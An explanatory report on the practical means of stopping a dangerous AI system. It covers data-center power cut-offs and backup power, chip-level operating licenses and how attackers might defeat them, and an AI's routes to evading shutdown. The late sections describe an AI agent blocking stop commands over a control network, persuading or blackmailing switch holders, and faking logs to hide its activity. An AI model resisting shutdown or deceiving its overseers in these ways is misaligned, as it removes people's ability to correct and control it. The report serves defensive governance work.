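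These durations also assume that every machine stays on. An operator who lost grid power could shut down most of the servers to make the fuel last much longer. At 10 megawatts, the same 1.3 million liters would last 480 hours, or 20 days, and batteries carrying a tenth of their normal load would last at least 50 minutes. The operator could still serve a model on that reduced supply, since serving needs far less computing power than training.

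A cooling failure may shorten these times. NERC points out that cooling equipment is critical to a data center's operation and sensitive to voltage disturbances. If it fails to restart while the servers run on batteries, a hall packed with AI chips can overheat before the batteries are empty. Chips that get too hot slow down and then switch off. An operator who wants to keep the servers running therefore needs generators for both the servers and the cooling.

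Some AI data centers have less backup than this. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the AI chips at its new Atlanta site could do without generators, UPS units and duplicate wiring because the grid supply there is dependable. If the utility cut power to a hall built this way, the chips would stop almost at once. Leaving out backup to save money makes sense for training, which can resume from a saved copy of its progress, but is harder to accept for a service that customers expect to be always available.

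### The data centers that left the grid in Virginia

Accidents in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers, have tested how these systems respond when many sites lose normal grid power at once. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, as it normally does, and the result was six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

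The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. NERC found that all of it came from data centers that had switched themselves to backup power, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Many of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute move the site to its own supply until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

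The largest event so far began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service. According to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. Early accounts put the loss at a little over 3,000 megawatts, but PJM's later review put it at about 3,800, as demand across its region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. A similar event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts.

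Little seems to change inside the buildings. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). A switch operates in a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current, the UPS begins drawing on its batteries, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The utility's meter, however, shows the demand disappearing.

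This is fairly strong evidence that grid disconnection alone does not stop a well-equipped data center. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events among their reasons for doubting that the authorities could rely on it. These events were a limited test, because each line fault was brief, the surrounding grid kept working, and the operators could reconnect when they chose. They don't show how many sites would still have been running two days later, when some would have needed fuel deliveries, but hours of backup power are enough to defeat an emergency cut-off.

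### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

The events also show that cutting off a large customer without warning is risky for a utility. A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand drops suddenly, generators briefly produce too much power. The surplus speeds up their rotors, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal 60 cycles per second. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or make other machines disconnect, as the second wave of data centers did in July 2026.

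So far the grid has recovered each time. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles per second and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which support the voltage when demand is high. In 2026 PJM reduced the output of power plants and restored the balance within nine minutes, while the reliability standards allow 30. NERC is more worried about future events, because planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not of this much demand.

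A single 100-megawatt data center is less than 3% of the demand that left the grid in July 2026, so a large grid should easily absorb the loss of one. An order to disconnect every AI data center in a region at once would be harder to absorb. Grid operators would want to lower the demand in stages, which takes longer, and to control its return. NERC warns that reconnecting large blocks of demand too quickly also causes problems.

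Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centers connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the July 2026 event that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing sites. NERC must submit an initial set by the end of 2026, and PJM expects rules requiring sites to stay connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027. Such rules have been in effect in Texas since August 2026.

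None of these rules would make a deliberate grid disconnection more effective, because a site that rides through a brief dip will still switch to backup power when the outage continues. But they could provide information that officials would need to plan a shutdown. NERC's draft criteria, as Savalia reports them, would register sites with a connected load of 20 megawatts or more, including many that rent space to other companies. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect the settings of the sites' UPS units and protective devices. The register would not show which models run at each site.

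### Data centers with their own power plants

Backup generators eventually run out of fuel, but a gas-fired power plant on the site can run for as long as its pipeline supplies gas. The best-known example is at Colossus, the supercomputer that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and that now belongs to SpaceX. xAI brought in gas turbines because the machines began running in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the electricity they needed. In July 2025 the county health department, which regulates air pollution there, permitted 15 turbines with a combined capacity of up to 247 megawatts. The site also has a grid connection and large batteries.

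If a data center has its own power plant, disconnecting it from the grid removes only part of its supply. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center had 60 megawatts of turbines on site. After a disconnection, it could turn off 40% of its load and run the rest indefinitely, if its controls could keep the turbines and the remaining load in balance. Companies build on-site plants mostly because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, but a plant can also keep a data center running after its grid power is cut, even if no one intended that.

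Shutting down a data center that runs on its own gas turbines requires cutting off their fuel. The turbines stop soon after someone closes the valve on the gas line, since the pipe between the valve and the turbine holds little gas. But the valve belongs to a gas company or to the site, so the electric utility cannot close it, and a plan that relies only on the utility would leave the turbines running. Some turbines can also switch to liquid fuel from a tank. The more sources of energy a site has, the more it makes sense to disconnect the chips directly instead of trying to cut off every source.

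The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) lets the state's utility commission require some large customers with on-site supply to reduce their load during certain events. The provision applies when a new large customer connects directly to a power plant that was registered as a stand-alone supplier to the grid by September 2025. It does not cover a new plant that a data center builds for itself.

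### Remote switches built for grid emergencies

The same Texas law comes close to requiring a remote switch. Before a customer of any size connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, its utility must have a protocol, with any necessary equipment installed, that "allow[s] the load to be curtailed during firm load shed". Firm load shed is the last resort in a shortage, when the grid operator orders utilities to cut off customers who pay for uninterrupted service. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities from this requirement, but it has no general exemption for data centers.

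The 75-megawatt threshold often mentioned in accounts of the law belongs to other provisions. One sets standards for new and expanded connections at sites above that size, though the commission may lower the threshold. A customer covered by those standards must tell its utility about backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all its other resources, it can have the utility require the customer to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". Another provision creates a service that pays customers of 75 megawatts or more to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

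A data center that switches to its own generators helps a grid short of electricity as much as one that shuts down, because both stop drawing power from the grid. A data center could therefore comply fully with a Texas emergency instruction while a dangerous AI system inside it kept running. The equipment that utilities install under the law could still help shut down such a system, since it gives them a tested way to disconnect a specific customer, but someone else would have to cut off the batteries and generators.

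Federal emergency orders go further by letting a grid operator require backup generators to run. During a heatwave, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended an order issued on June 30. From July 3 to July 7, it let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to use their backup generators and batteries in place of grid power. PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during the stage at which it would otherwise start cutting off customers. The order exempted backup supplies for hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control and similar services. According to the department, tens of gigawatts of backup generation were readily available and mostly unused.

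PJM had come close to using this authority on the evening of July 2, under the earlier order. The Department of Energy granted it again on September 1, in Order No. 202-26-41. These orders show that a grid operator can acquire emergency authority over a data center's equipment on the customer's side of the meter, but they are meant to keep the data center running. Stopping an AI system would take an instruction to leave the generators off, and whether any existing law supports such an instruction is a separate question.

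PJM also wanted a standing arrangement for cutting off data centers during power shortages. From June 2027, new data centers of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring new generating capacity with them would have been the first disconnected, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. The commission wrote that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", and the states regulate retail service. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory.

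FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load, which starts at 50 megawatts, and a registry of such customers. The decision concerned electricity shortages, and FERC did not consider AI emergencies, but it leaves PJM, the largest US grid operator, without a standing rule for disconnecting data centers before other customers. PJM can propose another plan, though a new rule may depend on the states. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes further proposals that PJM and other grid operators filed with FERC in November, some of them about making large customers more flexible.

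### Cutting off an agent on leased machines

Cutting the power could help somewhat against the hacking agent in the Brown white paper's hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm runs the agent on leased machines in a colocation data center. The agent creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing account and adapts faster than the organizations defending against it. But the building it runs in is known, and the case assumes that it cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere.

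Colgan and colleagues regard cutting a data center's grid supply as "at best a weak backstop". They see a court order as the realistic route if the companies involved will not act voluntarily. They list five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

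Suppose the firm leases one megawatt of racks in the 100-megawatt data center described above. If the utility disconnects the line, the whole building switches to backup power, which has enough fuel to keep the agent running for up to 48 hours. UPS units commonly alert servers when they are running on battery power so that the servers can save their work. An agent with access to those alerts would learn that something was wrong while it could still act, so disconnecting the utility line, the least selective way to cut the agent's power, would also give it the most warning.

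The data center's operator could do much better, because its records show which circuits feed the firm's racks and it can open both supplies to each rack between the UPS and the rack. If the racks contain batteries, staff must disconnect those too. The chips then stop within a fraction of a second, while the other 99 megawatts stay on. Cutting the racks' network connections at the same time or just before would keep the agent from sending out instructions or files if some racks lose power later than others.

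If the operator refuses to cut the power or can't be reached, the authorities need people on the site who know the building. They would have to open the same breakers or shut off the grid line, the generators and the batteries. A 100-megawatt site has at least 40 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, and each generator has its own engine controls and fuel line. Few police forces could do this without an electrician and an up-to-date wiring diagram, so they would need a plan before the emergency. A sealed switch between the batteries and the computers, installed and tested by the operator in advance, would save most of this work.

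The breakers also have to stay open. Data centers have automatic equipment that restores power by another route when one fails, and staff who do not know about the order may try to turn the power back on. Padlocks and tags, which electricians put on breakers so that nobody turns on a circuit while they are working on it, could prevent this. To check that the agent has stopped, somebody has to measure the current at the racks, preferably with a meter that has no network connection. A reading from the utility could not confirm this, because the Virginia data centers appeared from the grid to have shut down when they had not.

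The agent's accounts would stay open after the chips stopped, and other people or software could still use its credentials. The storage drives in the unpowered racks may be the best record of those credentials, so investigators should remove and copy the drives before anyone restores the power.

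## Could AI chips be built to stop unless they are given permission to run?

To cut a data center's power, someone has to find the building and open the right breakers. A switch inside the chips would work in any building and on any power supply. In the main proposals, each chip needs a signed permission, called an operating license, and stops computing when the license expires.

A simpler design would have the chip stop when it receives an "off" signal. James Petrie, who has published two designs for chip-level switches, argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that nobody can reliably send that signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A smuggler could easily arrange those conditions. Hiding the chip doesn't defeat a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless new licenses reach it. This design fails safe when the connection is lost, but that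 means a long network failure would stop legitimate work too.

### How a security block works

Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip constantly needs, such as addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is unavailable.
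2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed message is the license.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the operation until another license arrives.

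The signature relies on public-key cryptography. The authorizer signs each license with a private key, and the matching public key can only check signatures. The manufacturer wires the public key into each block, so attackers who took the chip apart and read everything in it still could not make a license.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old license. It is 128 bits long, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, every block using two licenses a day for five years. The paper puts the total at 36 trillion licenses, but those factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. With the correct total, the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. That is a tenth of the paper's figure, so its conclusion that the risk is negligible still holds.

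### What an attacker would have to defeat

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. To run the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, because a few broken parts can make the whole computation faulty. Petrie argues that having so many blocks reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

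One known attack uses a pulse of voltage or laser light to make a circuit skip a check. These pulses are unreliable even against a single circuit, and the blocks could make their checks at random moments so that one pulse would not disrupt them all. Another attack uses a focused beam of ions to rewire the circuits. The smallest features on advanced chips are too fine for most of these tools to edit, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip.

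The protection is weaker if all the blocks share a flaw. For example, a future quantum computer might break the signature method and unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and a license must include 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 in a typical license. That takes about 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year if the block enforces a one-second delay between attempts.

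Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with around a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a government that openly attacks chips in its possession is harder, and Petrie treats it as a more ambitious goal. The 10,000-chip target is better suited to preventing large training runs than to stopping a finished model, because an attacker who unlocked a few dozen chips by hand might have enough to run one.

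### Earlier versions

Operating licenses began mainly as a way to enforce export controls. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that every high-performance data-center chip should contain a security module. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip's built-in software was up to date and it had a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator, where the rules required one. CNAS compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Much of the technology was already in use, but companies had not generally designed it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

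Petrie's first design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), needed no new hardware. It would put the license check in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Each license is for one chip and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. Each license also has a serial number, and the chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than that of the last one it used.

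For this to work, the chip must reject both altered firmware and older versions that lack the license check. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 can do both. Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that within a year an update could reach chips already sold. The firmware would give little protection against physical attacks, although these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes similar firmware features against smuggling, says that they are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

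| Design | Where the chip checks the license | Could it reach existing chips? | Main technical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware version (2024) | Firmware | Yes, if they have the right security features and accept an update | A firmware flaw or a physical attack |
| Security module (CNAS, 2024) | One dedicated component | Only in an early firmware form | An attacker can concentrate on one component |
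| Security blocks (2025) | Thousands of circuits across the chip | No | A flaw common to all the blocks |

### Stolen keys and lost keys

All three designs depend on the keys that sign the licenses. A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licenses without tampering with the chips. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could issue new licenses, and the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

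Dividing the authority to sign licenses can reduce both risks. Suppose five organizations each hold a key, and a license needs signatures from any three. A thief then needs three keys, and the system still works if two are lost. If a license needs four signatures, a thief needs four keys, but losing two would disable every chip. The chips also stop if three holders refuse to sign under the first rule, or two under the second, so a higher threshold makes the switch easier to use in an emergency but also easier to abuse.

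Nobody has built a scheme like this for AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates shared control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and notes that designers haven't decided what happens when a signer doesn't respond. In a dead man's switch, an unresponsive signer has the same effect as one who refuses.

Replacing a stolen key is harder with security blocks than with firmware. The manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can substitute another, which also means the key can't be revoked if the matching private key is stolen. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. In the firmware version, an update can replace the key, but whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could also replace the entire license check.

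The authorizer also needs to know which chip it is licensing. In Petrie's main design, the random number does not identify the chip that produced it. If the authorities told an owner to stop one group of machines, the owner could submit those machines' numbers as if they came from another group. Limiting the number of licenses per owner would help, as would a variant of the block that combines a permanent identity number with a counter. Without such a check, the authorizer might have to refuse all of an owner's chips to be sure of stopping a few.

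### Licenses that last for days

Petrie recommends that licenses last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses another way. But a dangerous agent may do damage in minutes. Suppose each license covers two days of normal work and the owner replaces it as it runs out. If the authorizer stops signing at a random moment, the chip keeps running for another day on average, and two days at worst.

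It could run for longer still, because the allowance in the security blocks counts operations and has no expiry date. An owner who ran the chips at a tenth of their usual rate could make two days' allowance last 20 days. The firmware version has a different weakness, because an owner can save up unused licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after seeing proof that a chip has used its old ones.

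Shorter licenses, like the one-minute permissions that Nitzberg described, would stop the chips sooner once the authorizer stopped renewing them. In Petrie's example of a million chips, the authorizer has to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. Issuing one license a minute for each block would raise that to about 17 million. Engineers could reduce the number by letting all the blocks on a chip share a license, though the blocks would then be less independent. The harder problem is that any network failure longer than a minute would stop every chip that depended on the connection.

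A power cut-off would largely remove the delay. The allowance in Petrie's security blocks returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so switching the racks off for a moment would erase whatever was left. When the power came back, the chips would not compute until the authorizer signed new licenses. The operator would not have to keep the breakers locked open, and turning the power back on by mistake would not restart the model. However, every ordinary restart would also need the authorizer's approval. Firmware that stores several licenses on the chip would lose this benefit, because the chip could load the next one.

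### How close are these switches to working?

No public prototype of a hardware off-switch existed in April 2026, when Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Ansari rated such switches "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise gave controls built into chips the lowest of three grades for readiness, and gave the highest to controls that operators or authorities apply at the data center. In September 2026, Axios still described the CNAS licenses as a proposal in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

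Some of the technology is already on the market. Ansari cites RAND's comparison of operating licenses to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features when the customer pays for them. In RAND's version, a chip whose license expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel's product shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with locked features, but paying customers test those locks much less than a determined attacker would.

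The largest gap is the chips already in data centers, which have no security blocks and would take years to replace. A firmware update could reach some of them, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update where they can, or make it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. An owner who planned to misuse the chips would have good reason to refuse.

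Another possibility is to attach a separate guard processor to an existing chip to check everything passing into and out of it, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down, and that the guard processor is a single point of failure. Technicians would also have to visit every machine, which would require the owners' cooperation or the force of law.

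Chip tracking is further along. A chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100 chips. Tracking can't stop a chip, but it could show the authorities where to send someone to cut the power.

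### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which designs the H100, says its chips have no kill switches and never should have them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued this in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of access. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reject the idea firmly, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

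Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He points out that Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car, and says that customers should instead have software tools that they control. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it undermined users' trust.

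Some of this applies less to operating licenses than to a secret switch. CNAS argued in 2024 that licenses require no hidden access or secret monitoring, and the owner would know about them from the start. A license also would not let the authorizer read anyone's data, which the Clipper Chip was meant to allow. In a later 2024 paper, CNAS cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a built-in control that protects customers by allowing only legitimate system software to run. The comparison is limited because the Secure Enclave doesn't depend on a regulator's continuing permission.

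The argument about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure inside the chip, but the signing keys are still one outside it. An attacker who destroyed those keys, or blocked licenses for long enough, could shut down many chips at once. Dividing the keys among several holders reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Reber's examples also show that stopping is not always safe. A scanner that shuts down during an operation may harm the patient, so a design that is fail-safe for an AI data center could be dangerous in a hospital. CNAS would mostly limit the licenses to specialized data-center chips, which would exempt many of the devices on Nvidia's list. But hospitals and airports may still depend on services that run in those data centers, and a chip-level switch would stop those services along with everything else on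 the chip. Petrie mentions licenses for particular models or tasks as future work.

### What Congress has proposed

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The version introduced in May 2025 left "the door open" to remote kill switches, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 in March 2026 (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). This version barred mechanisms that affect how a chip functions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

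In June, Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered similar text for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have some way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Inspections and location checks would both qualify. The amendment explicitly does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Its requirements also would not apply to chips in the United States, where the hacking agent in the Brown white paper's case would be running.

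In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund cites this rule in its reply to Nvidia and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text is narrower, since it does not stop a company from building a kill switch or limit the Secretary's powers under other laws. The group defends location checks but, like Nvidia, opposes kill switches, so its reply does not answer Reber's case against a shutdown mechanism.

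Even location checks are disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argues that they could make chips less secure. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

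On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's tracking rules have a good chance of becoming law. If the final text keeps the June wording, the law could help the authorities find smuggled chips abroad but would not require any chip to have an off-switch.

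## Can the switch be kept beyond the influence of the system it stops?

Breakers, fuel valves and operating licenses can all stop an AI system without its cooperation, but somebody has to decide to use them, based on the information they have. That decision then has to reach equipment that other people designed, built and maintain. A capable system could interfere at any of these points without touching the breaker.

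Perez treats a system's ability to influence its own off switch as the main difference between AI and the machines that people have had to stop before. Only momentum works against a train's brakes. An AI agent with a reason to stay on can take the stopping mechanism into account, act against it, and corrupt the evidence that would justify a stop. Its four possible channels of influence are the network that carries the stop command, the people who decide whether to stop it, the information they base that decision on, and the tools and suppliers behind the equipment.

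### The network that carries the command

Many data centers connect their breakers, generators and cooling equipment to a control network so that a few people can run the site from one room or from another city. If the stop command travels over that network, an intruder who controls the network can block the command. If the breakers also report their positions over it, the intruder can make the command appear to have worked.

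Refineries and chemical plants faced this problem long before AI. A control system adjusts the valves and pumps to keep the process running. A separate safety system monitors a few dangerous conditions and shuts the plant down when it detects one. Engineers try to give the safety system its own sensors, processors and valves, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it. In an AI data center, the software that manages the computing and the power would be the control system, and the cut-off would be the safety system.

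The simplest safety systems contain no software. In a hard-wired relay, an electromagnet holds two contacts together for as long as current flows through its coil. Pressing the stop button interrupts the current, and a spring pulls the contacts apart, opening the circuit. The relay has no program to rewrite and no network address, so an intruder would have to alter it by hand.

Operators can use a one-way data link to check remotely whether a breaker is open. In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at the switch-room end and only a light detector at the other, so it can carry readings out of the room but no signals back in.

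Because of this isolation, someone has to go to the breaker and open it by hand. That may take a few minutes at a large site with staff on duty all night, but it could take an hour or more at a small, unstaffed site, and finished models can run at many such sites. Technicians also can't diagnose or update the equipment remotely, which is why owners so often reconnect it.

An attack in 2017 showed that intruders can reach a safety system if it has a network connection. They broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and put malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers were separate from the ordinary control system, but engineers could reprogram them over a network. Each had a key switch that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes.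 The malicious software caused a fault, and the controllers responded by shutting the plant down, as a fail-safe design should. A more careful attacker might have disabled the controllers without triggering a shutdown.

The attackers in 2017 were skilled people with time to prepare. In 2026, however, AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios at a Booz Allen laboratory, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models tested by the security company Frenos produced workable attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts.

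A breaker with no software and no network connection would have been out of reach in all of these cases. Anyone who can enter the room could still tamper with it, and someone could later connect it to a network for convenience.

### The people who decide

An AI system that cannot operate a breaker itself may still be able to persuade the person who controls it. AI systems are already better than expert humans at persuading people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI competed against laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 14 percentage points compared with a control conversation, and beat the debaters by 6 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save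 the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had practiced against it did as well as it did. The people they were trying to persuade were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their judgment of whether a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

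These results don't carry over directly to a control room. The participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger, with little at stake and no procedure to follow. Nobody tested whether an AI could talk a trained operator out of pressing a button, and an operator may be harder to persuade. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but a system trying to delay a shutdown might need to influence someone for only an hour.

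The most direct protection is to keep the people who hold the switch from talking with the system. However, an operator who cannot ask an agent what it is doing will sometimes stop a harmless one. The system could also still influence operators indirectly, because colleagues, executives and customers may use the same model in their daily work and pass on what it tells them. If operators do need answers from the system, short and slow ones may be safer, since these limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters in the experiments.

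A second protection is to involve more than one person. Nuclear weapons crews work under a two-person rule so that nobody can launch a missile alone. For an AI shutdown, one person must be able to stop the system, but restarting it must take two. Suppose two people hold the switch, and the system has an independent 20% chance of talking each of them out of using it. If a stop needs both holders, the system can block it by persuading either one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If either holder can act alone, the system has to persuade both, and the probability is 0.2², or 4%. If the system is equally likely to talk each holder into a restart, requiring both gives a 4% chance of a wrongful restart.

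In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater defend this kind of measure even against a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that an AI relying on it risks exposure, especially if several people have to agree. A published reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, treats this as the stronger part of their case but questions whether the AI's chance of success can reliably be made tiny. The doubt is reasonable, because the 4% assumes that the two holders are independent. If whatever convinces one has a 50% chance of convincing the other, the figure is 10%.

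The same reply mentions the AI-box experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often succeeded. The experiments are weak evidence about real systems because a human played the AI. The rules also required the gatekeeper to keep talking, which a person holding a switch need not do.

Giving many people the power to stop a system makes wrongful stops more likely. If each of ten holders has a 1% chance per year of stopping the site without good reason, the chance of at least one such stop in a year is nearly 10%. A holder who resists argument may still give in to blackmail. Operators can rotate the duty and keep the holders' names confidential, but a system that has broken into the company's records might still find them.

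### The information they decide on

Even if nobody can persuade or threaten the person holding the switch, that person won't use it if everything looks normal. In the Brown white paper's hacking case, false logs made everything look normal.

Perez compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Managers and engineers were behind that deception, and a court could punish them, whereas an AI agent could falsify the evidence on its own. The Volkswagen fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with their own measuring equipment and found far more pollution than the laboratory tests had shown.

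A data center can use the same principle. Meters that the AI system cannot write to could record the current drawn by each rack and the volume of data leaving the building, and store the readings where nobody can change them. Such meters can show that a supposedly idle machine is under heavy load, or that a shutdown has failed. They are much less useful for identifying the purpose of the work, because an agent hacking hospitals and an agent repairing software may draw the same power and send similar amounts of data.

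The victims of an AI system's actions often have the best evidence of the purpose behind them. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The people who control a shutdown switch therefore need a way to receive reports from outsiders that does not pass through the deployer's systems. Someone must also verify these reports, because a false one could trigger a needless shutdown.

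AI companies also use AI to monitor AI. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after the July incident. A monitoring model now reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

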